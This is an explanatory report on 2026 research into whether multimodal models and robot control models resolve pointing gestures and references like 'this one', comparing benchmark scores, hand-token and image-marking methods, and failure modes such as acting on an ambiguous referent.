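*Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) introduced EgoPoint-Bench, which has 10,567 questions about simulated images and 1,162 about real ones. For the simulated images, software placed a virtual person within about 3 m of an object in a 3D scene, turned the camera towards the object and rotated a virtual hand until its index finger pointed at it. For the real images, eight volunteers wore camera glasses in shops, homes, streets and zoos. They pointed at things that interested them and named each one aloud, so the researchers knew what each person meant.

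The questions test five abilities:

- basic perception, such as naming the object or its colour
- function and state, such as whether the object is edible
- spatial context, such as where it is in relation to other things
- reading text on the object
- resisting misleading questions, such as one about a part the object doesn't have.

The questions have three levels of wording. Some mention the gesture ("the object I am pointing at"), some give a vague location ("that thing over there"), and some say only "this".

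The researchers used 8,638 of the simulated questions for training and tuning, and tested models on the other 1,929 and all the real ones. Three volunteers answered 1,000 questions for comparison. The table shows the scores as of April 2026.

| Model | Simulated images | Real images | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.2% | 71.8% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 72.0% | 62.3% |
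| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.3% | 64.3% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 54.8% | 66.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3% | 58.1% | 58.2% |
| Guessing | 31.1% | 28.9% | 30.2% |

Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant did better on the real images, possibly because the volunteers chose things that had caught their attention. If those things also stood out in the image, a model that ignored the finger and picked the most noticeable object would often be right.

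On the real images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on reading text but only 66.6% on basic perception. Naming a jar or its colour is easy for a model like this once it has identified the jar the person means, so the lower score suggests it often selected the wrong object.

### Choosing the wrong object

The researchers examined 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, half of them about simulated images, and sorted the errors into three types. In *proximal distraction*, the model chose an object right beside the finger instead of following the finger's direction. In *gesture neglect*, it ignored the finger and answered about something else that stood out or was far away. In a *reasoning failure*, it found the right object but answered the question incorrectly.

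Proximal distraction and gesture neglect were the most common of the three groups of errors, so together they made up at least two-thirds of the total. They also matter most for a robot, because looking at the wrong jar makes it fetch the wrong one. It can still fetch the right jar if it only misjudges whether the jar is microwave-safe.

In one example, a user pointed at a white jacket hanging near a brown one. Because of the perspective, the finger appeared closer to the brown jacket in the image, and both models got the question wrong.

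The camera's position on the frame of the glasses can cause this even when a person has lined up a fingertip accurately with the target. Suppose the camera is 6 cm to one side of the eye, the fingertip is 60 cm away and the intended mug is 3 m away. In the image, the fingertip will cover a spot 24 cm to the side of the mug. If the mugs are 20 cm apart, the fingertip will appear much closer to a neighbouring mug than to the intended one.

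### Why "the object I am pointing at" did not help

Mentioning the gesture did not reliably make a question easier. On simulated images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.0% when the question mentioned pointing, 59.0% with wording like "that thing over there" and 59.5% with "this". On real images, the corresponding scores were 72.6%, 65.2% and 72.8%.

Li, Gao and colleagues suggest that the models only weakly connect words about pointing with the geometry of a pointing hand. The phrase "the object I am pointing at" directs the model to the finger without describing the object, so it does not help if the model cannot work out where the finger is aimed. "The white jacket" would be more useful because it describes something the model can recognise.

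Each simulated object appears in only one question, so the three kinds of wording are tested on different objects. The eight-point gap for Gemini 3 Pro may therefore partly reflect harder objects. Asking about the same image in all three ways would be a fairer test.

### Training on simulated hands

The researchers then trained eight open models on the simulated images alone and tested them on the real ones. All eight improved by 5 to 14 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B improved the most, from 58.1% to 72.0%. This is useful because software can produce labelled images of pointing hands much more cheaply than volunteers can.

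The same model improved more on simulated images, from 58.3% to 81.4%. According to the researchers, real pointing and real backgrounds vary in ways that the simulation does not cover. The way they built the images may also contribute to the difference, because the software aimed along the finger instead of from the eye. It also turned the camera towards the target, which put the target near the middle of the image, so a model could have learned to favour objects there.

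Much of the improvement on real images was on misleading questions, where Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 53.2% to 88.6%, compared with a rise from 47.8% to 60.4% on basic perception. An older model, LLaVA-1.5, rose from 69.4% to 95.4% on misleading questions but only from 36.5% to 37.5% on basic perception. It seems to have learned to recognize misleading questions without getting much better at identifying what a hand is pointing at.

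On real images, training also only brought Qwen3-VL-8B to the level that Gemini 3 Pro had reached without it. The trained model corrected between 57.0% and 72.4% of the 400 earlier errors, depending on the set of images. These percentages can overstate the improvement because they include lucky guesses and leave out questions that the model answered correctly before training but incorrectly afterwards.

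### EgoPointVQA and hand tokens

A single image cannot show someone pointing at one thing and then another. *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, March 2026) presented EgoPointVQA, a dataset of 4,000 simulated and 400 real videos. Twenty people recorded the real videos with Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The test uses 300 of the real videos and has 672 multiple-choice questions.

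The researchers also gave the model direct information about the hand. A multimodal language model works on *tokens*, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text or image. Choi and colleagues added a token for the hand, as follows:

1. The system takes 32 evenly spaced frames from the video and turns each into visual tokens.
2. A separate program estimates the 3D positions of 21 points on the hand in each frame, which gives 63 numbers.
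3. A small network turns the 63 numbers into a single *hand token*.
4. If the program is at least 50% confident that it has found a hand, the system puts the hand token right after that frame's visual tokens. Otherwise it adds nothing.
5. The language model processes the frames and hand tokens in order, together with the question, and chooses an answer.

The small network calculates

H = W₂ × g(W₁ × norm(k))

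where k is the list of 63 numbers, norm rescales it, g is a fixed curved function, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights that the network learns. H is the hand token. Because each one sits next to its own frame, the model can tell which gesture came first. On a version of the model with 8 billion parameters, the whole process increased the time per question from 2.58 to 2.84 seconds.

The table shows the results in March 2026, including those for InternVL3-14B before and after the researchers trained it with hand tokens.

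| Task | People | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-32B | InternVL3-14B | InternVL3-14B with hand tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the object | 98.2% | 75.6% | 63.7% | 63.1% | 73.8% |
| Order of several gestures | 94.3% | 53.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 69.6% |
| Position | 93.3% | 62.3% | 65.8% | 61.4% | 64.9% |
| Count similar objects | 92.8% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 54.2% |
| Colour, shape or material | 96.5% | 56.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
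| Use or suitability | 100.0% | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 82.5% |
| Average | 95.9% | 62.6% | 67.5% | 62.7% | 68.1% |

Hand tokens helped most with identifying the object, the task closest to reference resolution. The model with hand tokens had the highest average of any model tested, 68.1%, but Qwen3-VL-32B came within 0.6 points without special training. That difference means little with only 672 questions. GPT-5 was slightly better at identifying the object but much worse when the question depended on the order of several gestures, and following "put that there" requires both skills.

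Hand tokens accounted for most of the 8-billion-parameter model's improvement. It identified the object in 66.1% of cases before training, 68.5% after training without hand tokens and 75.0% after training with them. Supplying the same information by drawing an arrow from the fingertip on each frame gave 70.2%, and writing the hand's coordinates as text gave about 69%. Drawing the hand's joints on the frames lowered the score to 57.1%, perhaps because the marks covered part of the scene.

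The untrained 8-billion-parameter model's score for identifying the object fell from 66.1% to 61.3% when the researchers hand-picked the frames in which the gesture was clearest, so finding the right moment in the video did not seem to be the main problem.

Untrained models tended to choose prominent or central objects, much as in EgoPoint-Bench, or to mix up the first and second objects in a sequence. Models given hand tokens still failed on some videos in which the hand was blurred or partly covered, or the wearer's head moved so fast that the target left the picture. Both problems would probably be more common in ordinary use. Participants were also told to extend an index finger for at least two seconds, so the test provides little evidence about quicker gestures.

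### What a multiple-choice score hides

A multiple-choice score includes lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, its score s is

s = k + (1 − k) / 4

Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.4% on the four-option basic perception questions in EgoPoint-Bench, or about 47% after correcting for random guessing. On similar open-ended questions, it earned 33.2% of the available marks. Part of that drop may come from the marking, since GPT-4o graded the answers and could take marks off for imprecise wording.

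Multiple-choice options can also give away the answer. For EgoPoint-Bench, a language model wrote the wrong options. It was told to include one object from elsewhere in the picture, one that looked similar to the target and one that would suit the setting. The last two may not be in the picture, and a model taking the test can rule out any absent object without looking at the finger.

Choi and colleagues removed the hand from their videos to measure how often a model could identify the object from the scene alone. Their 8-billion-parameter model with hand tokens still identified it in 41.7% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. A model that received only the text of the question scored 16.7%, so the extra information must have come from the videos. The target may have been the most prominent or central object in many of them. On questions about the order of several gestures, removing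 the hand lowered the score from 66.1% to 21.4%, close to guessing, so those questions are a better test of whether a model follows the hand.

A model can answer correctly without finding the referent. If someone points at one of two identical mugs and asks "what is this?", "a mug" is correct whichever one the model chose. The same is true when someone points at one piece in a bowl of fruit and asks "can I eat this?" A robot must identify the specific mug or piece of fruit, and a score based on names does not measure whether it would reach for the right one.

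### EgoPoint-Ground: drawing a box around the target

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Beyond Language* with EgoPoint-Ground, a benchmark of 15,338 images. About 39% are real photographs from smart glasses, another 39% are AI-generated, and the rest are existing photographs that an AI model edited to look as if the viewer were pointing. In 63.7% of the images, at least two objects belong to the same category. In the main test, the model gets the image, a box showing where the hand is, and a vague phrase such as "this object". It must draw a box around the target.

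In March 2026, the best general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, passed the 0.5 IoU threshold on 70.1% of the real photographs, compared with 91.8% for people. Making a Qwen3-VL model work in steps raised the score to 81.8% without further training. The model first estimated the direction of the hand, then listed the objects along that line, and finally compared them with the phrase. It could decline to choose if nothing fitted well enough.

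This result does not show how much the model relied on the gesture. On one version of the test, the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B scored 68.4% with the phrase but no box for the hand, 61.2% with the box but no phrase, and 56.6% with neither. The hand was visible in the image throughout, and the instructions accompanying the phrase mentioned a finger pointing at something, so the 68.4% is a poor estimate of how well the model would do with the phrase and no gesture.

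The score with neither cue may be high because there are few objects to choose from. The images contain an average of 2.8 candidate objects, so a random choice would be right at least a third of the time, and noticeable targets would raise that further. People make up 47.1% of the targets. Drawing a box around a person in a street is a different task from choosing one mug from a row, so the overall score may overestimate how well a household robot would do.

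In two later papers, the same research group trained models specifically for this task. *PointVG-R* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, June 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find the hand, mark the base and tip of the finger, draw a ray and only then draw the target box. *VistaRef*, also from June 2026, describes another method that follows a ray from the finger. In October, Li and colleagues applied their Spatial Latent Reasoning to the newer Qwen3.5-4B. The table compares the scores at the 0.5 threshold.

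| Study | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | Best system in the study | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoPoint-Ground, real images, Li and colleagues, March 2026 | 68.8% | 81.8% | 91.8% |
| PointVG-R, Li and colleagues, June 2026 | 49.8% | 83.6% | 88.5% |
| Spatial Latent Reasoning, Li and colleagues, October 2026 | 58.9% | 87.8% | 90.9% |

The same untrained model scored from 49.8% to 68.8%, although all the studies used EgoPoint-Ground images or a dataset built from them. The choice of images and instructions evidently affects scores a lot, so the rise from 81.8% to 87.8% does not by itself show progress. The gap between model and human scores within each study is a better measure, and it narrowed from 10 points in March to about 3 in October.

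In the PointVG-R experiments, a model rewarded only for the final box scored 79.2%. Adding a reward for finding the hand raised the score to 83.3%, while further rewards for the fingertip and the ray raised it only to 83.6%. The hand reward may have helped so much because a model that first has to find the hand is less likely to ignore it. The fingertip and ray rewards made a larger difference at the stricter 0.7 threshold, where they raised the score from 72.2% to 74.5%.

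The October system scored 87.8% on the standard images but only 45.8% on a harder set, where several similar objects appear together. In most of the failures on the harder set, the system probably drew its box around the wrong object. Even at the looser 0.3 threshold, it passed on only half of these images, and in the other half its box barely overlapped the target or missed it completely. Some robots rely on a model like this to mark the object for them, so this mistake could send the arm to the wrong object.

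### Newer models

None of these tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. *EgoPathBench* (September 2026) tests GPT-6 Astra on first-person images, but the task is to plan a route to a goal described in words, with no pointing hand.

The newer models may well do better than the scores from March and April 2026. In EgoPointVQA, GPT-4o identified the object in 56.1% of cases and GPT-5 in 75.6%, both without special training for the task. The way a test asks for answers also affects the results. EgoPoint-Bench told models to answer directly, which may have lowered some of their scores. In the October study, the untrained Qwen3.5-4B passed the 0.5 threshold on 32.2% of the standard images when it had to answer immediately and 54.4% when it could reason first.

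Two results from October 2026 are reasons not to assume that the problem has gone away. The 45.8% on similar objects came from a model trained for exactly this task. In videos where the camera faces the speaker, a general model with 32 billion parameters produced a correct plan for only 27.5% of requests that relied on pointing or handling objects (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Instance-anchored interaction evidence*). Anyone choosing a newer model for smart glasses or a robot would learn most by testing it on rows of similar objects and scoring whether it picks the right one.

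## How robot control models are told which object is meant

Once a system has worked out which object a person means, it has to pass the answer to the controller that moves the robot's arm. In many recent robots this is a vision-language-action model (VLA), and most VLAs have no input for gestures. Some designers turn the gesture into text or draw it on the camera image, some add a new input for it, and others have the person mark the object on a screen instead of pointing.

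### Why "this one" is not enough

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Point What You Mean*, describe a standard VLA with the formula

a = π(l, I)

Here I stands for the current images from the robot's cameras, l for the text of the instruction and a for the robot's next action. Researchers call the trained network π a *policy*.

Suppose three identical mugs stand in a row. Someone points at the middle one, says "pick up this one" and lowers their hand out of view. The policy then receives the same text and images whichever mug the person meant, so on average it can do no better than a random guess.

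If the pointing hand stays in view, the images show which object is meant, but the policy may not have learned to use that information. *GIVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5, a widely used VLA, in scenes where a person pointed at one of three objects. Given plain camera images and an instruction, the robot moved towards the right object in 14 of 30 trials, compared with about 10 expected from guessing.

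### GIRAF: a language model writes the plan

An older approach keeps the gesture away from the control model altogether. In 2023, Lin, Cui and colleagues, in *Gesture-Informed Robot Assistance via Foundation Models*, presented GIRAF, which handles a request such as "give me that tool" in these steps:

1. A speech recogniser transcribes the words and records the time of each, so the system knows which video frame to examine.
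2. A hand detector and a classifier turn the gesture into a short text label, such as "pointing".
3. A language model, GPT-3.5, receives the words and the label and writes a short computer program.
4. When the program asks for the referent, the system keeps only the objects that could count as a "tool", extends a ray from the index finger and picks the object closest to it.
5. The robot carries out ready-made movements, such as picking up and handing over.

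The language model identifies what kind of thing the gesture indicates, such as a location for "put it over here" or a direction for "move a little bit this way". Ordinary code then calculates that location or direction. In early tests, the language model never produced a correct plan when it was given gestures as numerical hand positions.

Eleven people used GIRAF to direct a robot arm to open drawers in a 64-drawer cabinet and fetch tools. Success rates were more than 70% higher than with a language-only system. But each person had up to three attempts per target, and the researchers supplied the list of objects, so a first attempt in an unfamiliar room would probably fail more often.

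Lin and colleagues also counted errors at each step. Per instruction, GIRAF missed a gesture 0.07 times and chose the wrong referent 0.2 times. Some errors occurred because users described a drawer exactly but waved vaguely towards it. Others came from wrong labels. In one example, a user points at the leftmost screwdriver, but the system has labelled it as something else, so the filter for "screwdriver" removes it and the robot selects the middle one.

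This design makes such an error easy to trace, because an engineer can inspect the result of each step. But it passes on only the closest object and doesn't show when another was almost as close. MIGU, the newer system by Lu and colleagues, also separates interpretation from movement but gives every candidate a probability. In 100 real scenes, it did better than GIRAF and all the other systems tested.

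### GIVE: drawing the gesture on the image

GIVE changes the image the VLA receives but not the VLA's design. A program finds the joints of the person's hand in the image from the robot's body-mounted camera, and GIVE draws the hand's skeleton over them. If the person is pointing, it also draws a line extending from the index finger towards the objects.

The line is K times the finger's length in the image, where K is a fixed number. If the finger is 30 pixels long and K is 4, the line extends 120 pixels from the base of the finger. The line may be too short when the hand is far from the objects, and it does not show depth. In some such cases, the line pointed between two objects and the robot took the wrong one.

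GIVE also adds text. Once the hand has been still for a second, a multimodal language model describes the gesture and writes an instruction such as "pick up the target object and wait". The text leaves out the object's name because a wrong name could mislead the robot, and even a correct one would not distinguish two identical objects.

In the main test, a person pointed at a peach, a mango or a carrot. The robot had to pick up that item, wait for the person to hold out an open palm, and hand it over. Liu and colleagues trained π0.5 on 270 demonstrations of this task and ran 30 trials with each version. The table shows the share of all trials that reached each stage.

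| What the VLA received | Moved to the right object | Grasped it | Responded to the open palm | Handed it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain images | 46.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Images with hand skeleton | 56.7% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Images with skeleton and finger line | 70.0% | 60.0% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Skeleton, finger line and added text | 86.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The rise from 46.7% to 86.7% in moving to the right object is a better measure of how well GIVE resolves "this" than the rise from 0 to 80% in completed handovers, which is only partly due to better reference resolution. With the skeleton and line but no added text, the robot grasped the right object in 18 trials but responded to the open palm in only seven. The text mainly helped it recognize when to hand the object over.

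The test is still easy, with one gesture and three objects that look quite different. However, for two people who were not in the training data, the robot moved to the right object in 14 of 20 trials with GIVE and one of 20 without it.

### Drawn lines or added tokens

Liu and colleagues also tried giving π0.5 the hand's position as extra tokens, much as Choi and colleagues did for questions about videos. All the versions in this comparison left out the added text.

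| How the VLA received the gesture | Moved to the right object | Grasped it |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton and line drawn on the image | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Tokens added to the vision and language part | 63.3% | 33.3% |
| Tokens added to the part that generates movements | 36.7% | 6.7% |

The gap between 70.0% and 63.3% is only two trials, but the robot also grasped the object much more often with the drawn version. With tokens in the movement part, it chose the right object about as often as it would have by guessing. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar tokens disrupt what the VLA learned in its original training, whereas a drawn line is just another feature of an image.

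Tokens worked better in another study, *GesVLA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), which divides the work between two models. A reading model receives video frames in which the hand pauses, and tokens for the positions of the wrist and three joints of the index finger. It outputs the coordinates of the places the person pointed at, and the system draws them as dots on the robot's camera images. A control model then moves the arm, using the dots and a direct link to the reading model's internal representations.

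On three tasks with a real robot arm, this system succeeded in 50 of 60 trials, compared with 37 using the dots alone and 40 using the internal link alone. As with Gaze2Act, giving the control model the information in both forms worked better than using either one alone.

The amount of training may explain why the two studies disagree about tokens. GIVE used 270 demonstrations, while Guo and colleagues first trained their reading model on about 16,000 examples, made by adding computer-generated hands to pictures of real scenes. When they trained both models together instead of in two stages, success fell from 83.3% to 45.0%. A designer with few examples of pointing would probably do better to draw the gesture on the image. Testing this directly would require training both versions on the same large and small datasets.

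Guo and colleagues also tested the reading step separately, in 88 scenes with at least seven objects each. Someone said "Pick this up and put it there" while pointing at a block and then at a plate.

| Method | Individual targets correct | Both targets correct |
|---|---|---|
| GesVLA's reading model | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| Finger ray with object and depth detectors | 78.4% | 59.1% |
| General multimodal model, Qwen3.5-plus | 61.4% | 38.6% |

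A request like "put that there" is much harder than one with a single reference because the system must resolve two references correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting both right is the square of the chance of getting one right. For the finger ray, 0.784² is about 61%, close to the measured 59.1%. A system that resolves 80% of single references correctly would therefore fail on more than a third of "put that there" requests.

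Drawing on the image helps some models more than others. When Liu and colleagues asked a general multimodal model which object a person meant, adding the skeleton and line raised its accuracy from 40% to 90% in 20 trials. Xiao and colleagues drew object labels, hand skeletons and forearm lines on videos of people pointing at or handling objects. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's rate of correct plans from 23.1% to 30.8%, but a 32-billion-parameter model gained only 1.3 points.

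Those videos often contained several identical objects and a sequence of gestures, and a forearm line can miss the object when the wrist bends. On the requests that relied only on pointing, the larger model scored 21.5% with the drawings and 22.6% without them. Xiao and colleagues' own system, which tracks each object through the video, scored 42.6%, but only 16.9% when they also required every other object to stay in place. They checked the plans in software, so these scores don't include the grasping errors a real robot would make.

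### Point-VLA: a box on the first image

Yu and colleagues avoid the hand. In their system, Point-VLA, the user draws a box around the object in the image from an overhead camera and gives a short command such as "pick up". The policy becomes

a = π(l, I, B)

where B is the first image of the task with the box drawn on it. The robot continues to receive this marked image along with its current camera images, so it still has the reference after the person has stopped indicating the object.

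The researchers compared Point-VLA with a version of π0.5 that received only detailed text descriptions, such as "the egg in row 2, column 3". In four tasks, the robot had to pick up odd-shaped objects, unfamiliar objects, one of several identical bottles, or eggs from a tray. In two others, it had to place an object on a bare table or an egg in a tray. Point-VLA succeeded in 92.5% of trials on average, compared with 32.4% for text alone.

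A third system, Interleave-VLA, received text mixed with pieces of images that showed what the object looked like but not where it was. It picked up unfamiliar objects in 86.7% of trials but succeeded in only 33.3% with the identical bottles, where the image matched every bottle and so could not show which one was meant.

These scores do not measure how well a robot reads a hand, because the box had already identified the target. When someone points by hand, the chance of success is roughly

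P(system marks the right object) × P(robot completes the task with that mark)

With a correct box, the first factor is 1. Suppose a gesture reader supplied the box instead and was right 45.8% of the time, like the best system on EgoPoint-Ground's hard set of similar objects. With Point-VLA's 94.3% success on the identical bottles, the combined rate would be about 43%. This figure is an illustration, since the two tests used different images, but it shows that a high score with boxes is weak evidence of how well a robot would do with pointing.

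Point-VLA has a mode in which a multimodal language model uses a pointing hand to draw the box that marks the target, but Yu and colleagues give no success rate for it. In GesVLA's experiments, a VLA that relied on the finger-ray method to mark its targets succeeded in only 55% of trials with blocks and plates, close to the ray method's own accuracy of 59.1%.

Removing the gesture helps users who have a screen, because they can see whether the box is around the right object before the robot moves, much as Bolt's user could see the white x. A box can also mark a spot on an empty table, which is hard to describe in words. For these placements, success rose from 30% with text to 95% with a box, though an object placed up to 10 cm from the target counted as a success.

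Each trial also allowed two retries, so a trial scored as a success may include an earlier failed attempt. This makes little difference if the robot failed to grip an egg, but it matters more if the robot first picked up the wrong bottle, because the user would already have seen it act on the wrong object.

### When a clear description still fails

Yu and colleagues also gave the detailed descriptions to two general vision-language models, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen-VL-Max, and asked them to locate the targets. The models found about 70% of the targets in cluttered scenes and about 60% of those arranged in rows and columns. The robot policy that received text alone succeeded only 25% of the time.

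So the descriptions contained enough information to find the object in most cases. Difficulty with grasping cannot explain the gap either, because the robot succeeded 95% of the time when it had a box. The policy seems to have lost the information somewhere between the description and the movement. This is surprising because a VLA is usually built on a vision-language model, and the researchers had trained this one on many descriptions of position.

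A vision-language model could find the object and draw the box for the policy. If it found 65% of the targets and the robot then succeeded on 95% of those, the overall success rate would be about 62%, more than twice the rate with text alone. This would help when the instruction fully describes the object, but "this one" would still need a gesture or some other clue.

*Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) gives another example of a policy that uses a mark better than words. It tests robots on requests for a user's own object among similar ones. In a simulated task with a pen holder, marking the object raised how often the robot touched the right one from 10.5% to 89.2%, but raised the success rate only from 8.5% to 60.3%. Many of the remaining failures were therefore handling errors, which a success rate alone would not distinguish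 from choosing the wrong object.

### The form of the mark

A system can pass on an object's location in several forms, and the choice matters. Yu and colleagues compared a drawn box with the box's coordinates as text and with an image with everything except the object blacked out.

| What the VLA received | Egg from tray | Egg, tray moved | One bottle among several | Placing on a bare table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
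| Description in words | 10% | 13% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Box coordinates as text | 70% | 37% | 83% | 73% |
| Object only, rest blacked out | 43% | 10% | 73% | 77% |
| Box drawn on the image | 86.7% | 80% | 94.3% | 95% |

The coordinates and the drawn box contain the same information, but the policy used the drawn box better, especially after the tray moved. When given coordinates, it tended to learn fixed positions in the image. Blacking out the background removed the surroundings that distinguish one egg from the next.

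During training, Yu and colleagues also randomly shifted the images marked with the drawn box so that the policy would learn the object's position relative to its surroundings. Without this step, success with the moved tray fell from 80% to 20%. Larger changes to the scene may still cause errors, because Point-VLA never updates the box after the first image.

### DeicticVLA: clicks, masks and roles

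*DeicticVLA* uses a segmentation model, SAM 2, to turn the user's click on an object into a *mask*, the set of pixels the object covers, and to update the mask about 30 times a second as the object moves.

A mask can identify the object to pick up, the place to put it, or a landmark, such as "this" in "the tea next to this". The user can give instructions in words, clicks, or both. If the user only clicks, the VLA always receives the text "follow visual instruction", so the masks have to specify the task.

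The masks do not have separate labels for these roles. The version used on the real robot merges all the masks into one layer before passing them to the VLA. If someone clicks on a toy and a basket, the policy can infer that the toy goes into the basket. If they click on two bowls to have one stacked on the other, the merged layer does not show which bowl to lift. Correct clicks could then lead to the same kind of mistake as wrongly pairing "that" and "there".

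In simulation, the researchers compared four ways to give the masks to π0, an earlier version of π0.5. They drew a red box around each object, faded everything else, or supplied the mask separately, either before or after the network that processes the image. To measure how much the policy used the marks, they calculated the difference between its success rates with and without them.

| How the VLA received the masks | Average success, familiar layouts | Gain from marks, objects rearranged | Gain from marks, eight identical bowls |
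|---|---|---|---|
| Red box | 95.6% | 28 to 29 points | 11 to 16 points |
| Faded background | 95.0% | 25 to 26 points | 1 to 6 points |
| Mask added before image processing | 95.4% | 9 to 10 points | 3 to 4 points |
| Mask added after image processing | 94.1% | 25 to 29 points | 1 to 2 points |

The ranges cover clicks with and without words. In familiar layouts, the policy could complete most tasks without any mark because the arrangement of objects often revealed the task, so all four methods seem equally good there. The identical bowls are a better test. The red box helped most, while with the other methods the robot more often took the wrong bowl even though the mask was correct. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that a box works well because it keeps the surroundings visible.

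For the real robot, the researchers nevertheless added the mask after image processing, partly because this leaves the camera image unchanged. They compared a policy trained on all three kinds of instruction with one trained on words alone.

| Policy and instruction | Blocks, familiar wording | Blocks, new wording | Toys from the training set | Toys of unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on words alone | 70.8% | 18.8% | 67.5% | 33.3% |
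| Trained on all three, words | 29.2% | 18.8% | 62.5% | 16.7% |
| Trained on all three, words and clicks | 50.0% | 68.8% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Trained on all three, clicks alone | 45.8% | 93.8% | 75.0% | 100% |

The 100% for unseen categories comes from only 12 trials with each kind of instruction, so the true rate could be lower. A robot with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of 12 successes in a row. The 16.7% for words is two successes out of 12, and the policy trained on words alone had four, so part of the gap between clicks and words comes from the joint training. The clicks had a large advantage because the robot did not need to know words such as "cucumber" or "monkey". As with Point-VLA's boxes, nobody had to interpret a pointing hand.

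In the block task, joint training cut the robot's success with familiar wording from 70.8% to 29.2%. Yu and colleagues found no such loss with Point-VLA, which did at least as well with text as a policy trained only on text. They had about two hours of demonstrations for each of 12 scenes, while the real-robot data for *DeicticVLA* totaled less than an hour. With so little data, adding clicks may leave too few examples of ordinary spoken requests. The loss would matter in a home, where the same person might click on one object and name the next.

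The block results also show that a robot can grasp the wrong object even when the mark is correct. With familiar wording, the robot succeeded in only about half of the trials that used clicks, fewer than the policy trained on words alone. When it failed, it tended to grasp whichever block looked large in its wrist camera, even though the mask in the overhead image marked a different one.

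## How a misread reference becomes an unintended action

A robot that has misread "that" can still carry out every later step correctly. *FIT-MAC* (2026) describes a robot instructed to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box and put it on a plate. An object detector found the bowls, but the vision-language model choosing among them picked the one next to a ramekin. The controller then grasped that bowl, an error that a better gripper would not have prevented.

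Misread references are not always the main reason robots fail. *UniManip* (2026), which describes a system for free-form commands, gives a rate of 0.16 for failed grasps and 0.05 for errors in identifying what the command referred to. But a failed grasp often leaves the object roughly where it was, while acting on the wrong target changes something the speaker wanted left alone.

The evidence on how misread references lead to unintended actions comes from experiments, mostly in simulation or with written plans. It is better evidence of how these errors arise than of how often they happen in people's homes.

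### The robot acts on its best guess

In the earlier example with three mugs, the words and the gesture gave mug B a probability of 65% and mug C 34%. If the system passes only "mug B" to the controller, the arm will pick up B just as smoothly as if the probability had been 99%.

Some systems always produce a plan. Xiao and colleagues' system for videos of people pointing calculates how far its best plan scores above the nearest alternative, but returns that plan however small the margin. A separate step would have to reject doubtful plans.

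General models also tend to act when they should ask. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) used 1,250 photographs from five robotics datasets and generated 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline or question. Each model received a photograph and an instruction, and described what it would do as the robot. Another model classified whether each answer was a plan of action, and its labels matched human judgements on 97.5% of a sample of 200 answers.

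The table shows how often each model declined or asked, as of May 2026. The last column covers all eight kinds of instruction in the test, including some that were physically impossible.

| Model | Several objects fit ("the wooden block") | No clue to the referent ("move that over there") | Object not in the scene | Request already fulfilled | All instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.0% | 20.5% | 75.2% | 28.5% | 39.0% |
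| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 23.7% | 59.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.8% | 4.0% | 47.7% | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 31.7% | 7.0% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 19.3% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1.4% | 1.8% | 23.2% | 7.6% | 9.2% |

The second column is the most relevant to this report because the photographs contained no gesture to explain "that" or "there". Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for planning robot actions, still proposed an action for 97% of these instructions. Most of the models did worst when several objects fitted the description. When an object is absent, nothing in the scene matches the description, but when there are several wooden blocks, "the wooden block" seems to fit as soon as the model finds any one of them.

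Yeke and colleagues had a language model sort GPT-5.4's unsuitable plans by type of error. In the largest group, 964 plans, GPT-5.4 made an arbitrary choice, such as moving the block on the right when the instruction fitted several blocks. In another 702, it treated an uncertain referent as confirmed. GPT-5.4 Mini declined or asked for clarification in 14.2% of cases without reasoning but only 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting, perhaps because the extra reasoning went into making a plan look workable.

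These rates depend heavily on the prompt. The standard prompt asked for "concise and action-oriented" answers and did not mention declining. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, Yeke and colleagues added a rule that allowed the models to decline, with examples. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 then declined or asked in 93.6% of cases, up from 18.2%, and GPT-5.4 Mini in 88.6%, up from 15.4%. The models could evidently recognise most of the problems but did not respond to them by default. However, a robot should not simply have carried out any of the instructions tested, so the results do not show how often the revised prompt would make a robot question a clear request.

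### The robot follows a habit from training

A VLA can also reach for the wrong object because it barely uses the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a test in which researchers replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with random letters. The robot still picked up the salad dressing, making almost the same movements as before.

*LangForce* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained and tested without instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received instructions. If a scene almost always comes with the same task, a model can learn what to do from the scene alone, so a high success rate is weak evidence that it follows instructions.

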